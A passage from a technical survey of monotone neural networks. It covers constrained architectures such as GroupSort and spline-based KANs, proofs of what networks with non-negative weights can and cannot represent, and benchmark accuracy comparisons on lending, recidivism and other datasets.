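Activations don't have to be non-decreasing in this design. GELU, for example, would be admissible after a slight rescaling, because its slope never exceeds about 1.13. ReLU is admissible too, but it limits what the network can learn. On the box from −1 to 3 with k = 1, B requires

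g(x) = B(x) − x = min(|x|, 1),

whose slopes are −1, 1 and 0. In a ReLU network, a slope of 1 requires positive paths with a total size of at least 1, and a slope of −1 requires negative paths with a total size of at least 1. So P is at least 2, which breaks the limit. Nolte and colleagues cite the same failure for the function |x|.

They therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of units without setting any of them to zero. If one group contains x and −x, the larger output is |x|. If the next group contains |x| and the constant 1, the smaller output is min(|x|, 1), which is exactly the g that B requires on this box. No weight is larger than 1 and each later unit has at most one incoming weight, so the network stays within the limit.

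The designer has to choose k in advance. If the true relationship is steeper than 2k anywhere, the network cannot fit it there, as Igel also points out. If k is very large, g has to fall at almost its maximum rate wherever the function should be flat.

The network can normalise its weights in every forward computation to keep them within the limits, or training can adjust the weights after each step. In 2022, a particle physics experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was using this design to decide in real time which proton collisions to record. The physicists wanted a collision to count as more interesting when certain measurements were more extreme, even for kinds of collision that no training data could contain.

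### Splines on the connections

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learnable function of one variable on every connection, and its units add up their inputs. Each function is usually the sum of a fixed base activation and a spline, which is a smooth chain of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. If every such function is non-decreasing and has a non-negative weight, the network is monotone, because sums and compositions of non-decreasing functions are also non-decreasing.

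Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *MonoKAN*, use cubic Hermite splines, which are defined by a value and a slope at each knot. For the spline to be monotone, the values must not decrease from knot to knot and the slopes must not be negative, but this is not enough. Suppose the spline rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, with a slope of 4 at both ends. The curve is then

6t³ − 9t² + 4t,

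which climbs to 0.56 at t = 1/3, falls to 0.44 at t = 2/3 and climbs again. Slopes at the knots that are much steeper than the average rise force the curve to double back.

MonoKAN therefore divides each end slope by the average slope of the interval and requires the squares of the two ratios to add up to at most 9. In the example, both ratios are 4, so their squares add up to 32. Multiplying both slopes by 3/√32 reduces them to about 2.12, which makes the curve monotone. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since end slopes of 3 and 3 fail it but still give a monotone curve.

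After each training step, the algorithm corrects the parameters. It sets negative weights and slopes to zero, raises any knot value that is lower than the one before it, and shrinks slopes that are too steep. If two neighbouring knot values are equal, it sets both slopes to zero. Each correction to a slope brings it closer to zero, so correcting one interval can't make its neighbour non-monotone. The paper calls this a projection, although the algorithm doesn't always move to the nearest allowed point, as a projection normally would. For example, it changes the knot values 1 and 0 to 1 and 1, although ½ and ½ would be nearer.

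MonoKAN extends each spline as a straight line beyond its outermost knots, so the guarantee covers all inputs. For partial monotonicity, it constrains the connections that leave the monotone features and every connection in later layers. The base activation must also be non-decreasing. This rules out SiLU, a common choice in KANs, because it decreases for inputs below about −1.28.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, avoid the corrections with a design called MKAN. It uses B-splines, which are weighted sums of fixed bump-shaped functions. Inside the range of the knots, the slope of a B-spline is a sum of non-negative functions multiplied by the differences between successive coefficients. If the coefficients increase, the spline therefore increases too. MKAN builds them from unrestricted parameters ω₁, ω₂, …:

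γ₁ = ω₁,  γₖ = γₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ).

For example, the parameters 0, 0, −2 and 1 give the coefficients 0, 1, 1.14 and 3.85. Any parameters give increasing coefficients, so ordinary training works without a correction step. The connection weights are also exponentials, and ReLU replaces SiLU as the base activation.

The exponentials can cause numerical trouble when the parameters are very large, although weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, prevented this in the experiments. MKAN's knots also cover a fixed range. A standard B-spline returns to zero outside that range, so it can decrease there. An implementation has to keep the sums in hidden layers within the range or extend the splines beyond it, as MonoKAN does. Krasnov and colleagues leave partial monotonicity for future work and propose handling it with masks on individual connections.

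### Always monotone, or only after a correction

Reparameterised networks are monotone throughout training, including at random initialisation, whereas networks that rely on a correction are guaranteed to be monotone only after it has run. A copy saved between a training step and the correction may not be monotone, nor may a network that is later fine-tuned without the correction.

| Design | Constraint | Admissible activations | When the guarantee holds |
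|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, reparameterised | Weights are exponentials, squares or absolute values | Any non-decreasing function | For all parameter values |
| Non-negative weights, reset | Negative weights become zero after each step | Any non-decreasing function | After each reset |
| Min-max network | Non-negative weights on monotone features | Maximum and minimum, or smooth versions | For all parameter values, if reparameterised |
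| Deep lattice network | Ordered table entries and non-negative linear weights | Interpolation in the table | After training enforces the constraints |
| ReLU with its reflection | Non-negative weights | A convex function such as ReLU, its reflection and a bounded version | For all parameter values, if reparameterised |
| Non-positive weights | Non-positive weights in an even number of layers | Any non-decreasing function | For all parameter values, if reparameterised |
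| Activation switch in every layer | None on the weights | Any non-decreasing function | For all parameter values |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | Limits on the size of the weights | Any function with slopes between −1 and 1, preferably GroupSort | For all parameter values if the network normalises its weights, otherwise after projection |
| MonoKAN | Ordered knot values, limited slopes, non-negative weights | Cubic Hermite splines with a non-decreasing base activation | After each correction |
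| MKAN | Increasing coefficients and positive weights, both from exponentials | Cubic B-splines with ReLU | For all parameter values, within the range of the knots |

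## Which functions does the constraint rule out, and how much larger must the network be?

If the true relationship is monotone, requiring a monotone function does not rule it out. Requiring the signs of the weights to prove monotonicity can be much more restrictive. ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot represent even network B. With other units, networks can approximate every monotone function, but sometimes only if they are exponentially larger.

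### What monotonicity alone costs

A monotone (non-decreasing) function can't exactly fit a target function that decreases anywhere. Network A falls by 2 between x = 0 and x = 2. A monotone function must be at least as high at x = 2 as at x = 0, so it differs from A by at least 1 at one of these points. In general, the smallest possible worst-case error is half the target's largest fall, and the average of the upper and lower envelopes that COMET uses achieves this error.

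Suppose the true function f is monotone and an ordinary ReLU network g is within ε of it everywhere on a box. The upper envelope of g at x is the maximum of g over x and the inputs below it in the monotone features. Because f is monotone, its value at each of those inputs is at most f(x), so g is at most f(x) + ε at all of them, and the envelope is at most f(x) + ε. The envelope is also at least g(x), which is at least f(x) − ε. It is therefore a monotone function within ε of f everywhere on the box.

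This envelope is continuous and consists of finitely many flat pieces. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute any such function exactly. So exactly monotone ReLU networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box as closely as we like, provided their weights can have either sign. The new network may be much larger than g, and we usually can't tell from the signs of its weights that it is monotone.

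### Non-negative ReLU networks are convex

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, whatever its size, depth and biases. The input features are convex because they are linear. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is the larger of a convex function and 0, which is what a ReLU computes. The outputs of every layer are therefore convex functions of the input.

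B is not convex. It equals 0 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 3, but the line from the first point to the last has a height of only 4/3 at x = 1. A convex function N that misses B by at most e at these three points must satisfy

2 − e ≤ N(1) ≤ 4/3 + e,

so e is at least 1/3. The network 1/3 + (4/3)ReLU(x) achieves this error on the box from −1 to 3, so a thousand more units would not help.

Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) use the square root as their example in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. At x = 1/4, the square root is 1/2, while the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is at 1/4. Because of this gap of 1/4, every non-negative ReLU network differs from the square root by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. The line x + 1/8 differs from it by at most 1/8 over that interval.

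For a lender, convexity means each extra unit of income must raise the score by at least as much as the one before, so the score cannot show diminishing returns. This also holds for partially monotone networks in which the monotone features pass only through non-negative weights and ReLU units, because the free features act as constants when held fixed.

### Why these networks cannot compute a maximum

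The constraint also rules out some functions that are both monotone and convex, such as the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂). Bakaev and colleagues prove that non-negative ReLU networks can't even approximate it.

This is because the slopes of such a network never decrease as a feature rises. Raising a feature never lowers any unit's weighted sum, so it can switch units on but never off. The slope in a feature is the sum of the path products through the units that are on, and none of these products is negative. Raising *any* feature can therefore add products to this sum but never remove them.

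The slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ can fall when both features rise. It is 1 at (0.5, 0.1) but 0 at (0.6, 0.9), where x₂ is larger.

This also rules out approximation. If slopes can only grow, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must raise the output at least as much when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0:

N(1, 1) − N(0, 1) ≥ N(1, 0) − N(0, 0).

For the maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The errors at the four corners have to make up this difference of 1, so at least one is ¼ or more. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ¼ has a maximum error of ¼ on the whole square.

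Bakaev and colleagues prove the stronger result that the average error over the square is at least 1/1024. The four-corner comparison raises this bound to 1/12. For a smaller square with sides of ½ and its lower-left corner at (s, t), the errors at the four corners must add up to at least ½ − |s − t|. Averaging over all such squares gives the 1/12.

In lending terms, these networks can represent a rule that requires both a good income and good savings, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). They can't represent a rule that either one is enough. An unrestricted network needs only one hidden unit for this:

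max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The network has two paths from x₁, a direct one with product 1 and one through the unit with product −1. Its slope in x₁ is therefore 1 or 0, and the network is monotone, but it fails the sign test.

Convexity and growing slopes are separate conditions. The product x₁x₂ has growing slopes on the unit square but is not convex, since it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and ¼ halfway between them. Nor are the two conditions always enough. Bakaev and colleagues show that they suffice for monotone piecewise linear functions of two features if doubling the inputs always doubles the output. With three features they don't. The function

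max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

is monotone and convex and has growing slopes, but no non-negative ReLU network computes it exactly. Nobody has yet found a complete description of the functions that these networks can compute.

The problem with the maximum is specific to ReLU. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of one weighted sum and zero, while a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Hertrich and Stargalla (2026) note in *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* that maxout networks with non-negative weights can compute every convex monotone piecewise linear function. They are still limited to convex functions.

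### Functions that need many layers

Among the functions that non-negative ReLU networks can compute, some need a great many layers. Bakaev and colleagues define

m₁ = ReLU(x₁),  mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁).

Written out, mₙ is the largest of 0, xₙ, xₙ + xₙ₋₁ and so on up to the sum of all n inputs. If the inputs are daily changes in a bank balance, mₙ is the largest total gain over any run of days that ends today, or 0 if every such run shows a loss. The definition directly describes a network with n hidden layers. Bakaev and colleagues prove that no non-negative ReLU network with fewer hidden layers computes mₙ exactly, however wide its layers are.

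The proof represents each function as a shape. Each sum in the list gives one corner, whose coordinates are the sum's coefficients. For m₂ the corners are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the shape is a triangle. For m₃ it is a tetrahedron, and in general it is a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle. Adding two functions adds every point of one shape to every point of the other, and applying a ReLU to a function joins the origin to its shape.

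If a simplex is a sum of shapes, each of those shapes is a scaled copy of the simplex or a single point. Adding units therefore can't form a simplex from simpler shapes, so some ReLU must form it by joining the origin to an earlier shape. The face opposite the origin is a copy of the simplex for mₙ₋₁, which earlier layers must already have formed. Repeating the argument removes one layer each time, so the network needs n layers.

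Without the sign constraint, two hidden layers are enough to compute mₙ and every other continuous piecewise linear function. Brunck and colleagues give two proofs of this, and a version of one in the proof-checking language Lean. An earlier conjecture held that the maximum of n numbers needs log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Several of the same researchers had already disproved it by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of the conjectured three.

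Two layers can be extremely wide, though. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-layer network for the maximum of N inputs. For three inputs, its layers have 7 and 5 units. For ten, they have 56 and about 1.25 trillion. Comparing the ten inputs in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, takes about 30 units across four hidden layers. The theorem on mₙ therefore concerns only depth, and doesn't show that an unrestricted network would be smaller.

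### Threshold units: three hidden layers

Replacing ReLU with another activation, such as a threshold, can remove the restriction to convex functions. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With one feature, a single hidden layer of these units with non-negative weights can fit any monotone data, because the units can combine into a non-decreasing step function. With two or more features, one hidden layer can't fit all monotone data.

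Mikulincer and Reichman argue this from three data points, (2, 0) and (0, 2) with the label 0 and (1, 1) with the label 1. Their proof leaves out the output bias, which they say is easy to add. But with a bias of −1, a single hidden layer can fit all three points by adding the outputs of two units, one that is on when x₁ ≥ 1 and one that is on when x₂ ≥ 1. Adding a fourth point, (0, 0) with the label 0, fixes the argument. Any unit that is off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1) is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), because twice its larger weight is at least the sum of its two weights. The rises in the network's output from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2) must therefore add up to at least the rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In the data, the first two rises add up to 0, but the rise to (1, 1) is 1.

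Three hidden layers are enough for any number of features. Mikulincer and Reichman call this four layers, since they count the output. For n data points with d features, sorted by label, their network works as follows:

1. The first layer has a unit for each feature of each data point, which is on if the input is at least as high as the point in that feature.
2. The second layer has a unit for each data point, which is on if the input is at least as high as the point in every feature.
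3. The third layer has a unit for each position in the sorted list, which is on if the input is at least as high as some data point at that position or later.
4. The output adds up the steps from each label to the next for all the third-layer units that are on.

If the labels are zero or more, the network outputs the highest label among the data points that the input matches or exceeds in every feature, or zero if there are none. The network has dn + 2n hidden units, and all its weights are non-negative.

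If a monotone network matches a monotone function f on a fine enough grid of points, it also approximates f well between them. Suppose x lies in a grid cell with lowest corner x⁻ and highest corner x⁺. Then f(x) and the network's output at x both lie between f(x⁻) and f(x⁺), so they differ by at most f(x⁺) − f(x⁻). An unrestricted network could match f at the same grid points and still rise and fall between them.

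If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, Mikulincer and Reichman's bound for an error of ε on the unit cube is

(d + 2)(L√d/ε)ᵈ

units. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 800 units for two features and 12 quadrillion for ten. The growth comes from the number of grid points rather than from the sign constraint. Whether two hidden layers would do is an open question.

Threshold units are hard to train because their slope is zero wherever it is defined. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what non-negative weights allow than as a practical method for building networks.

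### Activations that flatten on alternating sides

Sartor and colleagues extend the result to activations that are easier to train. Their theorem requires non-negative weights and three hidden layers whose non-decreasing activations level off on alternating sides. ReLU levels off on the left and its reflection, R(t) = min(t, 0), on the right. Such networks can fit monotone data at any finite set of points, so by the grid argument they can approximate every continuous monotone function on a box.

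To see why alternation helps, put one activation inside the other:

ReLU(R(αx − ½) + 1).

This function is 0 up to x = −1/(2α), rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1/(2α), and stays there. With α = 10, it rises between −0.05 and 0.05, and a larger α makes the rise as steep as we like. Reversing the order of R and ReLU gives R(ReLU(αx + ½) − 1), which is the same step lowered by 1. ReLU alone can't produce either step, because a convex function can't level off once it has started to rise.

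Replacing every threshold unit with such a step would double the number of hidden layers. Sartor and colleagues avoid this by using only the flat side of each activation. For example, the activations can be ReLU, R and ReLU, in that order, with the data points again sorted by label. If a later point has a higher label than an earlier one, it must be higher in at least one feature. A steep first-layer ReLU can therefore be zero at the earlier point and large at the later one.

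A second-layer unit then combines several of these outputs. For two outputs a and b, neither of them negative, it can compute

R(λ(a + b) − 1).

This is −1 if both are zero and 0 if their sum is 1/λ or more. For a large λ, the unit indicates whether all its inputs are zero, which happens at the chosen data point but at no point with a higher label. The third layer does the same with signs reversed. For inputs c and d that are zero or negative, ReLU(λ(c + d) + 1) is 1 if both are zero and 0 if their sum is −1/λ or less. These units can pick out all the data points from a given position in the list onwards, and the output adds up the steps between labels as before.

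Sigmoid and tanh level off on both sides, so the theorem covers them without any alternation. It also covers ReLU with non-positive weights, which amounts to the same alternation. Leaky ReLU doesn't level off on either side, and Sartor and colleagues leave open whether it can work with its own reflection.

| Units | Weights | Can approximate every continuous monotone function on a box? | Hidden layers that suffice |
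|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Non-negative | No, only some convex ones | – |
| Maxout | Non-negative | No, only the convex ones | – |
| Threshold, sigmoid or tanh | Non-negative | Yes | 3 |
| ReLU alternating with its reflection | Non-negative | Yes | 3 |
| ReLU | Non-positive | Yes | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU alternating with its reflection | Non-negative | Open | – |
| ReLU | Any signs that give a monotone function | Yes | 2 |

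A network of ReLUs and reflections with non-negative weights can approximate max(x₁, x₂) arbitrarily closely but cannot compute it exactly. The maximum has a kink along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. To create it, some unit's sum would have to be zero along a stretch of the diagonal. Since the sum never falls as either feature rises, it would then be zero on the whole square that has that stretch as its diagonal, so the unit would be flat there and have no kink. Sill's min-max networks can compute the maximum exactly because they take maxima directly.

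### One unit for each data point

Non-negative threshold networks can approximate every monotone function, but they may need many units. Suppose a network must fit n data points, each at least as high as the one before in every feature, with labels that rise at every step. As the input moves from one point to the next, threshold units in the first layer can switch on but never off. If none switches on between two neighbouring points, the later layers receive the same signals for both, so the outputs are equal. A different unit must therefore switch on at each step, which means the first layer needs at least n − 1 units.

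Mikulincer and Reichman state the bound as n, but it should be n − 1. For example, a single unit that switches on at ½ fits two data points, with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1.

Unrestricted threshold networks can use fewer units because their units can also switch off, so the same few units can produce many different patterns. Mikulincer and Reichman cite constructions that use on the order of √n units, plus a number that depends on how close together the points are. For a million well-separated data points, that means on the order of a thousand units instead of 999,999.

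This bound doesn't apply to ReLU, whose output keeps changing after the unit switches on. If the labels lie on a straight line, a network needs no hidden units to fit them.

### Exponentially many units

The gap can be far larger than a square root. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that there are monotone functions of d features, each between 0 and 1, for which

- an unrestricted threshold network can achieve any fixed error ε > 0 with a number of units that grows only polynomially in d, and
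- a threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least exp(dᵅ) units, for some α > 0, to keep its error below ½ everywhere.

Their functions come from the theory of logic circuits. A circuit combines true-or-false inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates, and a monotone circuit has no NOT gates. Éva Tardos found a monotone function that ordinary circuits can compute with polynomially many gates but that monotone circuits need exponentially many gates to compute. Its inputs record which pairs of points in a graph are joined by a line. Its value never falls when a line is added, and it lies between the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other and the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours.

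This function accepts only inputs of 0 and 1, but a network's features can take any value in between. Mikulincer and Reichman therefore treat each feature as the probability that a line is present, draw the lines independently, and take the expected value of Tardos's function. For the simpler function "at least one of two lines is present", this gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The extended function is still monotone, because raising a probability only makes lines more likely.

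Suppose a small non-negative threshold network stays within ½ of the extended function. If every input is 0 or 1, rounding the network's output to the nearest whole number gives Tardos's function. Beimel and Weinreb proved that a monotone circuit of polynomial size can replace any threshold unit with non-negative weights. Replacing every unit in the network this way would give a monotone circuit for Tardos's function that is smaller than any such circuit can be, so no such network exists.

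To build the unrestricted network, Mikulincer and Reichman start from a random procedure that draws many graphs with the given probabilities, computes Tardos's function for each one with an ordinary circuit, and averages the results. If the inputs are rounded to a limited number of digits and enough graphs are drawn, the chance of a bad estimate is so small that some fixed choice of the random numbers gives a good estimate for every input. Building that choice into the network removes the randomness. The network uses negative weights to implement the circuit's NOT gates.

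The proof covers only threshold units, and Mikulincer and Reichman expect a proof for sigmoids to require new ideas. One possible starting point is the lower bounds they cite for circuits whose gates compute monotone functions of real numbers.

Hertrich and Stargalla prove a similar gap for maxout units and exact computation. Their function takes a weight for each directed edge between n nodes and returns the largest total weight of a directed spanning tree with a fixed root. It is monotone and convex, so non-negative maxout networks can compute it, but the number of units they need grows exponentially in n. Unrestricted maxout networks need at most a constant multiple of n³ units. Non-negative ReLU networks can't compute the function with fewer units than non-negative maxout networks, because a ReLU is a special case of a maxout unit.

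The advantage of unrestricted networks here comes from subtraction. *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (2021) compares neural networks with circuits that can only add and take maxima. It identifies two operations that only the networks can perform, subtraction and multiplication by arbitrary constants. At the time it was unclear how much the multiplication contributed. Hertrich and Stargalla show that the circuits still need exponential size for directed trees even when they can multiply by positive constants.

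### Monotone encoders

Krasnov and colleagues instead measure size by the number of outputs. They consider an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of N numbers so that similar inputs end up close together. Suppose a smooth encoder places the items of a finite dataset in separate balls, and k of its N outputs are not monotone. They prove that some encoder with N + k outputs, all non-decreasing in every feature, sorts the items into the same groups, though the balls may become stretched. Since k is at most N, doubling the number of outputs is always enough.

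The idea is to write an output that sometimes falls as the difference of two that never do. For example, x² falls between −1 and 0, but on the box from −1 to 1

x² = (x² + 2x) − 2x,

and neither x² + 2x nor 2x ever falls there. An encoder that outputs both keeps all the information in x². Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1, of which x² puts the first and last together. The new outputs are (−1, −2), (0, 0) and (3, 2). A long, thin ellipse can contain the first and last points without the middle one.

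One extra output is always enough. We can add the same steep multiple of the sum of the features to every output that sometimes decreases, and use that multiple as the extra output. Subtracting it from the changed outputs recovers the originals. An extra output is sometimes necessary, because no single non-decreasing output can group −1 with 1 and leave out 0.

The theorem applies to smooth encoders of any architecture, but it doesn't limit the number of hidden units. It also doesn't guarantee that the final prediction is monotone, because a classifier that compares distances between the encoder's outputs can still put −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in another.

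### Worst cases and ordinary problems

The lower bounds on size and depth are worst cases, since each concerns a function or dataset chosen because it is hard for constrained networks. For example, the chain of n data points requires the network to reproduce every label exactly, which is rarely sensible with noisy records. The exponential bound for threshold networks leaves α unspecified, so we can't tell from it whether the gap is noticeable at 20 features or only at 20,000. Hertrich and Stargalla ask whether their directed trees are an isolated case or one of many such functions, and what makes a function hard for monotone networks.

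The positive results are similarly limited, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Mikulincer and Reichman leave the training of non-negative networks to future work. The restriction to convex functions, by contrast, affects ordinary problems, because it rules out any score with diminishing returns to income.

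## How much accuracy does the guarantee cost on real data?

Designs that guarantee monotonicity now score about equally well on the datasets that researchers usually test. The standard tables don't show whether an unconstrained network would do better, because every model in them is either monotone or trained to be.

### The usual datasets

Most papers reuse four datasets from Liu and colleagues, along with their choice of monotone features.

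| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Features | Monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | A new crime within two years | 6,172 | 13 | 4 (counts of earlier convictions and juvenile offences) |
| Blog Feedback | Comments on a blog post in the next 24 hours | 54,270 | 276 | 8 |
| Loan Defaulter | Default on a loan | 488,909 | 28 | 5 (bankruptcies, debt-to-income ratio, credit score, length of employment, income) |
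| Chest X-Ray | Chest disease | 5,606 | 4 and an image | 2 (age, number of follow-up examinations) |

Later papers often add two smaller datasets that Sivaraman and colleagues used. Auto MPG describes 398 cars by seven features, and predicted fuel economy must fall as three of them rise. Heart Disease has 13 features for each patient, and the prediction must be monotone in two of them.

The score for Blog Feedback is the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), so lower is better. Only 3% of the dataset's features are monotone, so a network can use most of its inputs without restriction. A good score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a network would lose if most features had to be monotone.

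### Certified and non-negative networks in 2020

Liu and colleagues compared their certified networks with networks of the same size whose weights were all non-negative. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Certified | Non-negative weights | Difference on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% ± 0.2 | 67.3% ± 0.9 | 19 of 1,235 people |
| Blog Feedback | 0.158 ± 0.001 | 0.168 ± 0.001 | – |
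| Loan Defaulter | 65.2% ± 0.1 | 65.1% ± 0.1 | 70 of 70,212 loans |
| Chest X-Ray | 66.3% ± 1.0 | 64.7% ± 1.6 | 18 of 1,122 records |

The certified networks did better on all four datasets, but only on Blog Feedback is the lead large compared with the spread between training runs. That spread doesn't include the error from using a limited test sample. An accuracy of 68.8% on 1,235 people has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Some of that error cancels when two networks are tested on the same people, but how much depends on how often the networks disagree, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

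The Chest X-Ray result depends on retraining ResNet-18, the part of the model that reads the image, which had already been trained on other pictures. When Liu and colleagues left ResNet-18 unchanged, the certified network scored 62.3%. Boosted decision trees scored 64.4% with the same fixed image features, and two lattice models scored 65.3% and 65.4%.

Later runs suggest that the non-negative networks did poorly largely because they used ReLU, which limits them to convex functions. Sartor and colleagues used sigmoid units instead and got 69.3% on COMPAS and 0.154 on Blog Feedback, both better than the certified networks. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) reports 69.2% and 0.158 for non-negative networks with tanh units. Differences in tuning may also have played a part. When Liu and colleagues increased a single hidden layer from 40 units to 100, their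 validation accuracy on COMPAS rose from 62.2% to 68.0%, which is more than any gap between methods in their comparison.

### Later scores, and who produced them

Papers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of retraining the models, so the table below shows who trained each network. Some of the ± values come from very few runs, such as MonoKAN's, which are standard deviations over three runs.

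| Design | Trained by | COMPAS accuracy (%) | Blog Feedback error | Loan Defaulter accuracy (%) | Auto MPG squared error | Heart Disease accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, then certified | Liu and colleagues | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 0.158 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights | Liu and colleagues | 67.3 ± 0.9 | 0.168 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Sartor and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1 |
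| ReLU with its reflection | Runje and Shankaranarayana, as listed by Sartor and colleagues | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0 |
| ReLU with its reflection | Polo-Molina and colleagues | 65.3 ± 0.0 | 0.156 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.0 | 9.05 ± 0.25 | 86 ± 1 |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.0 | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2 |
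| Bounded slope plus linear term | Polo-Molina and colleagues | 68.7 ± 0.0 | 0.158 ± 0.003 | 65.3 ± 0.0 | 6.23 ± 0.50 | 81 ± 3 |
| Activation switch | Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1 |
| MonoKAN | Polo-Molina and colleagues | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 0.155 ± 0.000 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 6.18 ± 0.02 | 89 ± 0 |
| MKAN (2026) | Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.5 | 6.7 ± 4.2 | 90 |

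The same design can score differently when different researchers run it. Runje and Shankaranarayana's design has 69.2% on COMPAS in one row of the table and 65.3% in the next, a gap of 3.9 points, while all the other designs score within 2.3 points of each other. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities* also reran it and got 69.2%. Polo-Molina and colleagues report that MonoKAN beats existing methods on four of the five datasets, but on COMPAS this depends on their own reruns. The scores published earlier for the two rival designs, 69.2% and 69.3%, are both higher than MonoKAN's 69.0%.

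The choice of features also affects the scores. When Nolte and colleagues kept only a few important features of Blog Feedback, their error fell from 0.160 to 0.155. MonoKAN's score also comes from a 20-feature version of that dataset, so its lead over the certified network may be partly due to feature selection.

COMPAS may be so easy to fit that it can't distinguish between designs. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% with 37 parameters, while the certified network scored 68.8% with 23,112. If 37 parameters are enough, we can't tell from this dataset whether a constraint limits what a larger network can represent. The best score in the table has risen by 0.8 points since 2020, or about ten people in a test set of 1,235. After six years of work on the same records, some of that gain could come from settings that happen to suit them.

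*Learning Monotonic Probabilities* offers a better-controlled comparison because the same team trained every method ten times on six datasets. Its six strictly monotone designs scored between 69.2% and 69.8% on COMPAS and between 65.2% and 65.3% on Loan Defaulter. On the Adult census data, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The designs differed more there, from 0.760 for the non-negative network to 0.784 for the best. But the non-negative network had the lowest average error of the six on Auto MPG.

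### Comparisons with unconstrained networks

To measure how much accuracy is lost to monotonicity, researchers have to train similar networks with and without the constraint under the same conditions. Polo-Molina and colleagues did this with records of 488 job candidates, predicting suitability from two psychometric test scores. Of the four KANs they trained, two were unconstrained, one was monotone in the first score, and one was monotone in both. All four classified 85% of the test records correctly. But with only about 98 candidates in the test set, a difference of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

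Accuracy also did not reveal the violations. One unconstrained network rated a candidate below another who had scored lower on the first test and the same on the second. The network that was monotone only in the first test score still violated monotonicity in the second.

Other direct comparisons also found little loss of accuracy, including Sivaraman and colleagues' test of their envelopes, which correct an ordinary network's predictions. Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, and the classifiers were almost as accurate with the monotonicity constraint as without it. However, the constraint applied to two internal units, not to the pixels.

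The guarantee did reduce accuracy in the particle physics application that Nolte and colleagues describe. The network has to pick out decays of heavy particles, which tend to travel farther before decaying than the background does. In simulated collisions, an unconstrained network learned to reject some candidates that had travelled especially far, because the training data also contained background of that kind. The monotone models kept such candidates but found a few percent fewer of the true decays overall. The physicists accepted this because the monotone models' detection rate stayed nearly constant for long-lived particles.

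Krasnov and colleagues found that a monotone encoder trained without labels may need more outputs to match an unconstrained one. They tested each encoder by classifying every item from its ten nearest neighbours among the encoder's outputs. On handwritten digits and on measurements of dry beans, the monotone encoder did worse than an unconstrained one with the same number of outputs, but better when its own outputs were doubled. This fits their theorem that doubling the outputs is always enough. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, the monotone encoder did better even at equal size.

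Monotone networks can also be harder to train, even when the target is monotone. In Sartor and colleagues' test with x + cos x, the unconstrained network reached the lowest training loss. Wider networks with their activation switch nearly matched that loss, while sigmoid networks with non-negative weights learned much more slowly.

### Does a penalty avoid the cost?

*Learning Monotonic Probabilities* tested two penalty methods, and neither came first on any of the six real datasets, even though a penalty lets a network violate monotonicity where that fits the data much better. One of the two had the lowest score of all nine methods on four datasets, including COMPAS and Loan Defaulter.

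These networks also lack the guarantee, and Alif and Afrin found genuine violations even with their strongest penalty method. So far there is little sign that accepting some violations improves accuracy, although two penalty methods are a small sample and better tuning might help them.

A simulated task gave a more mixed result. The networks had to predict quantiles, such as the value that 10% of outcomes fall below. By definition, a higher quantile can never have a lower value, so the correct output is monotonic in the quantile level. The table gives the average absolute error.

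| Method | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
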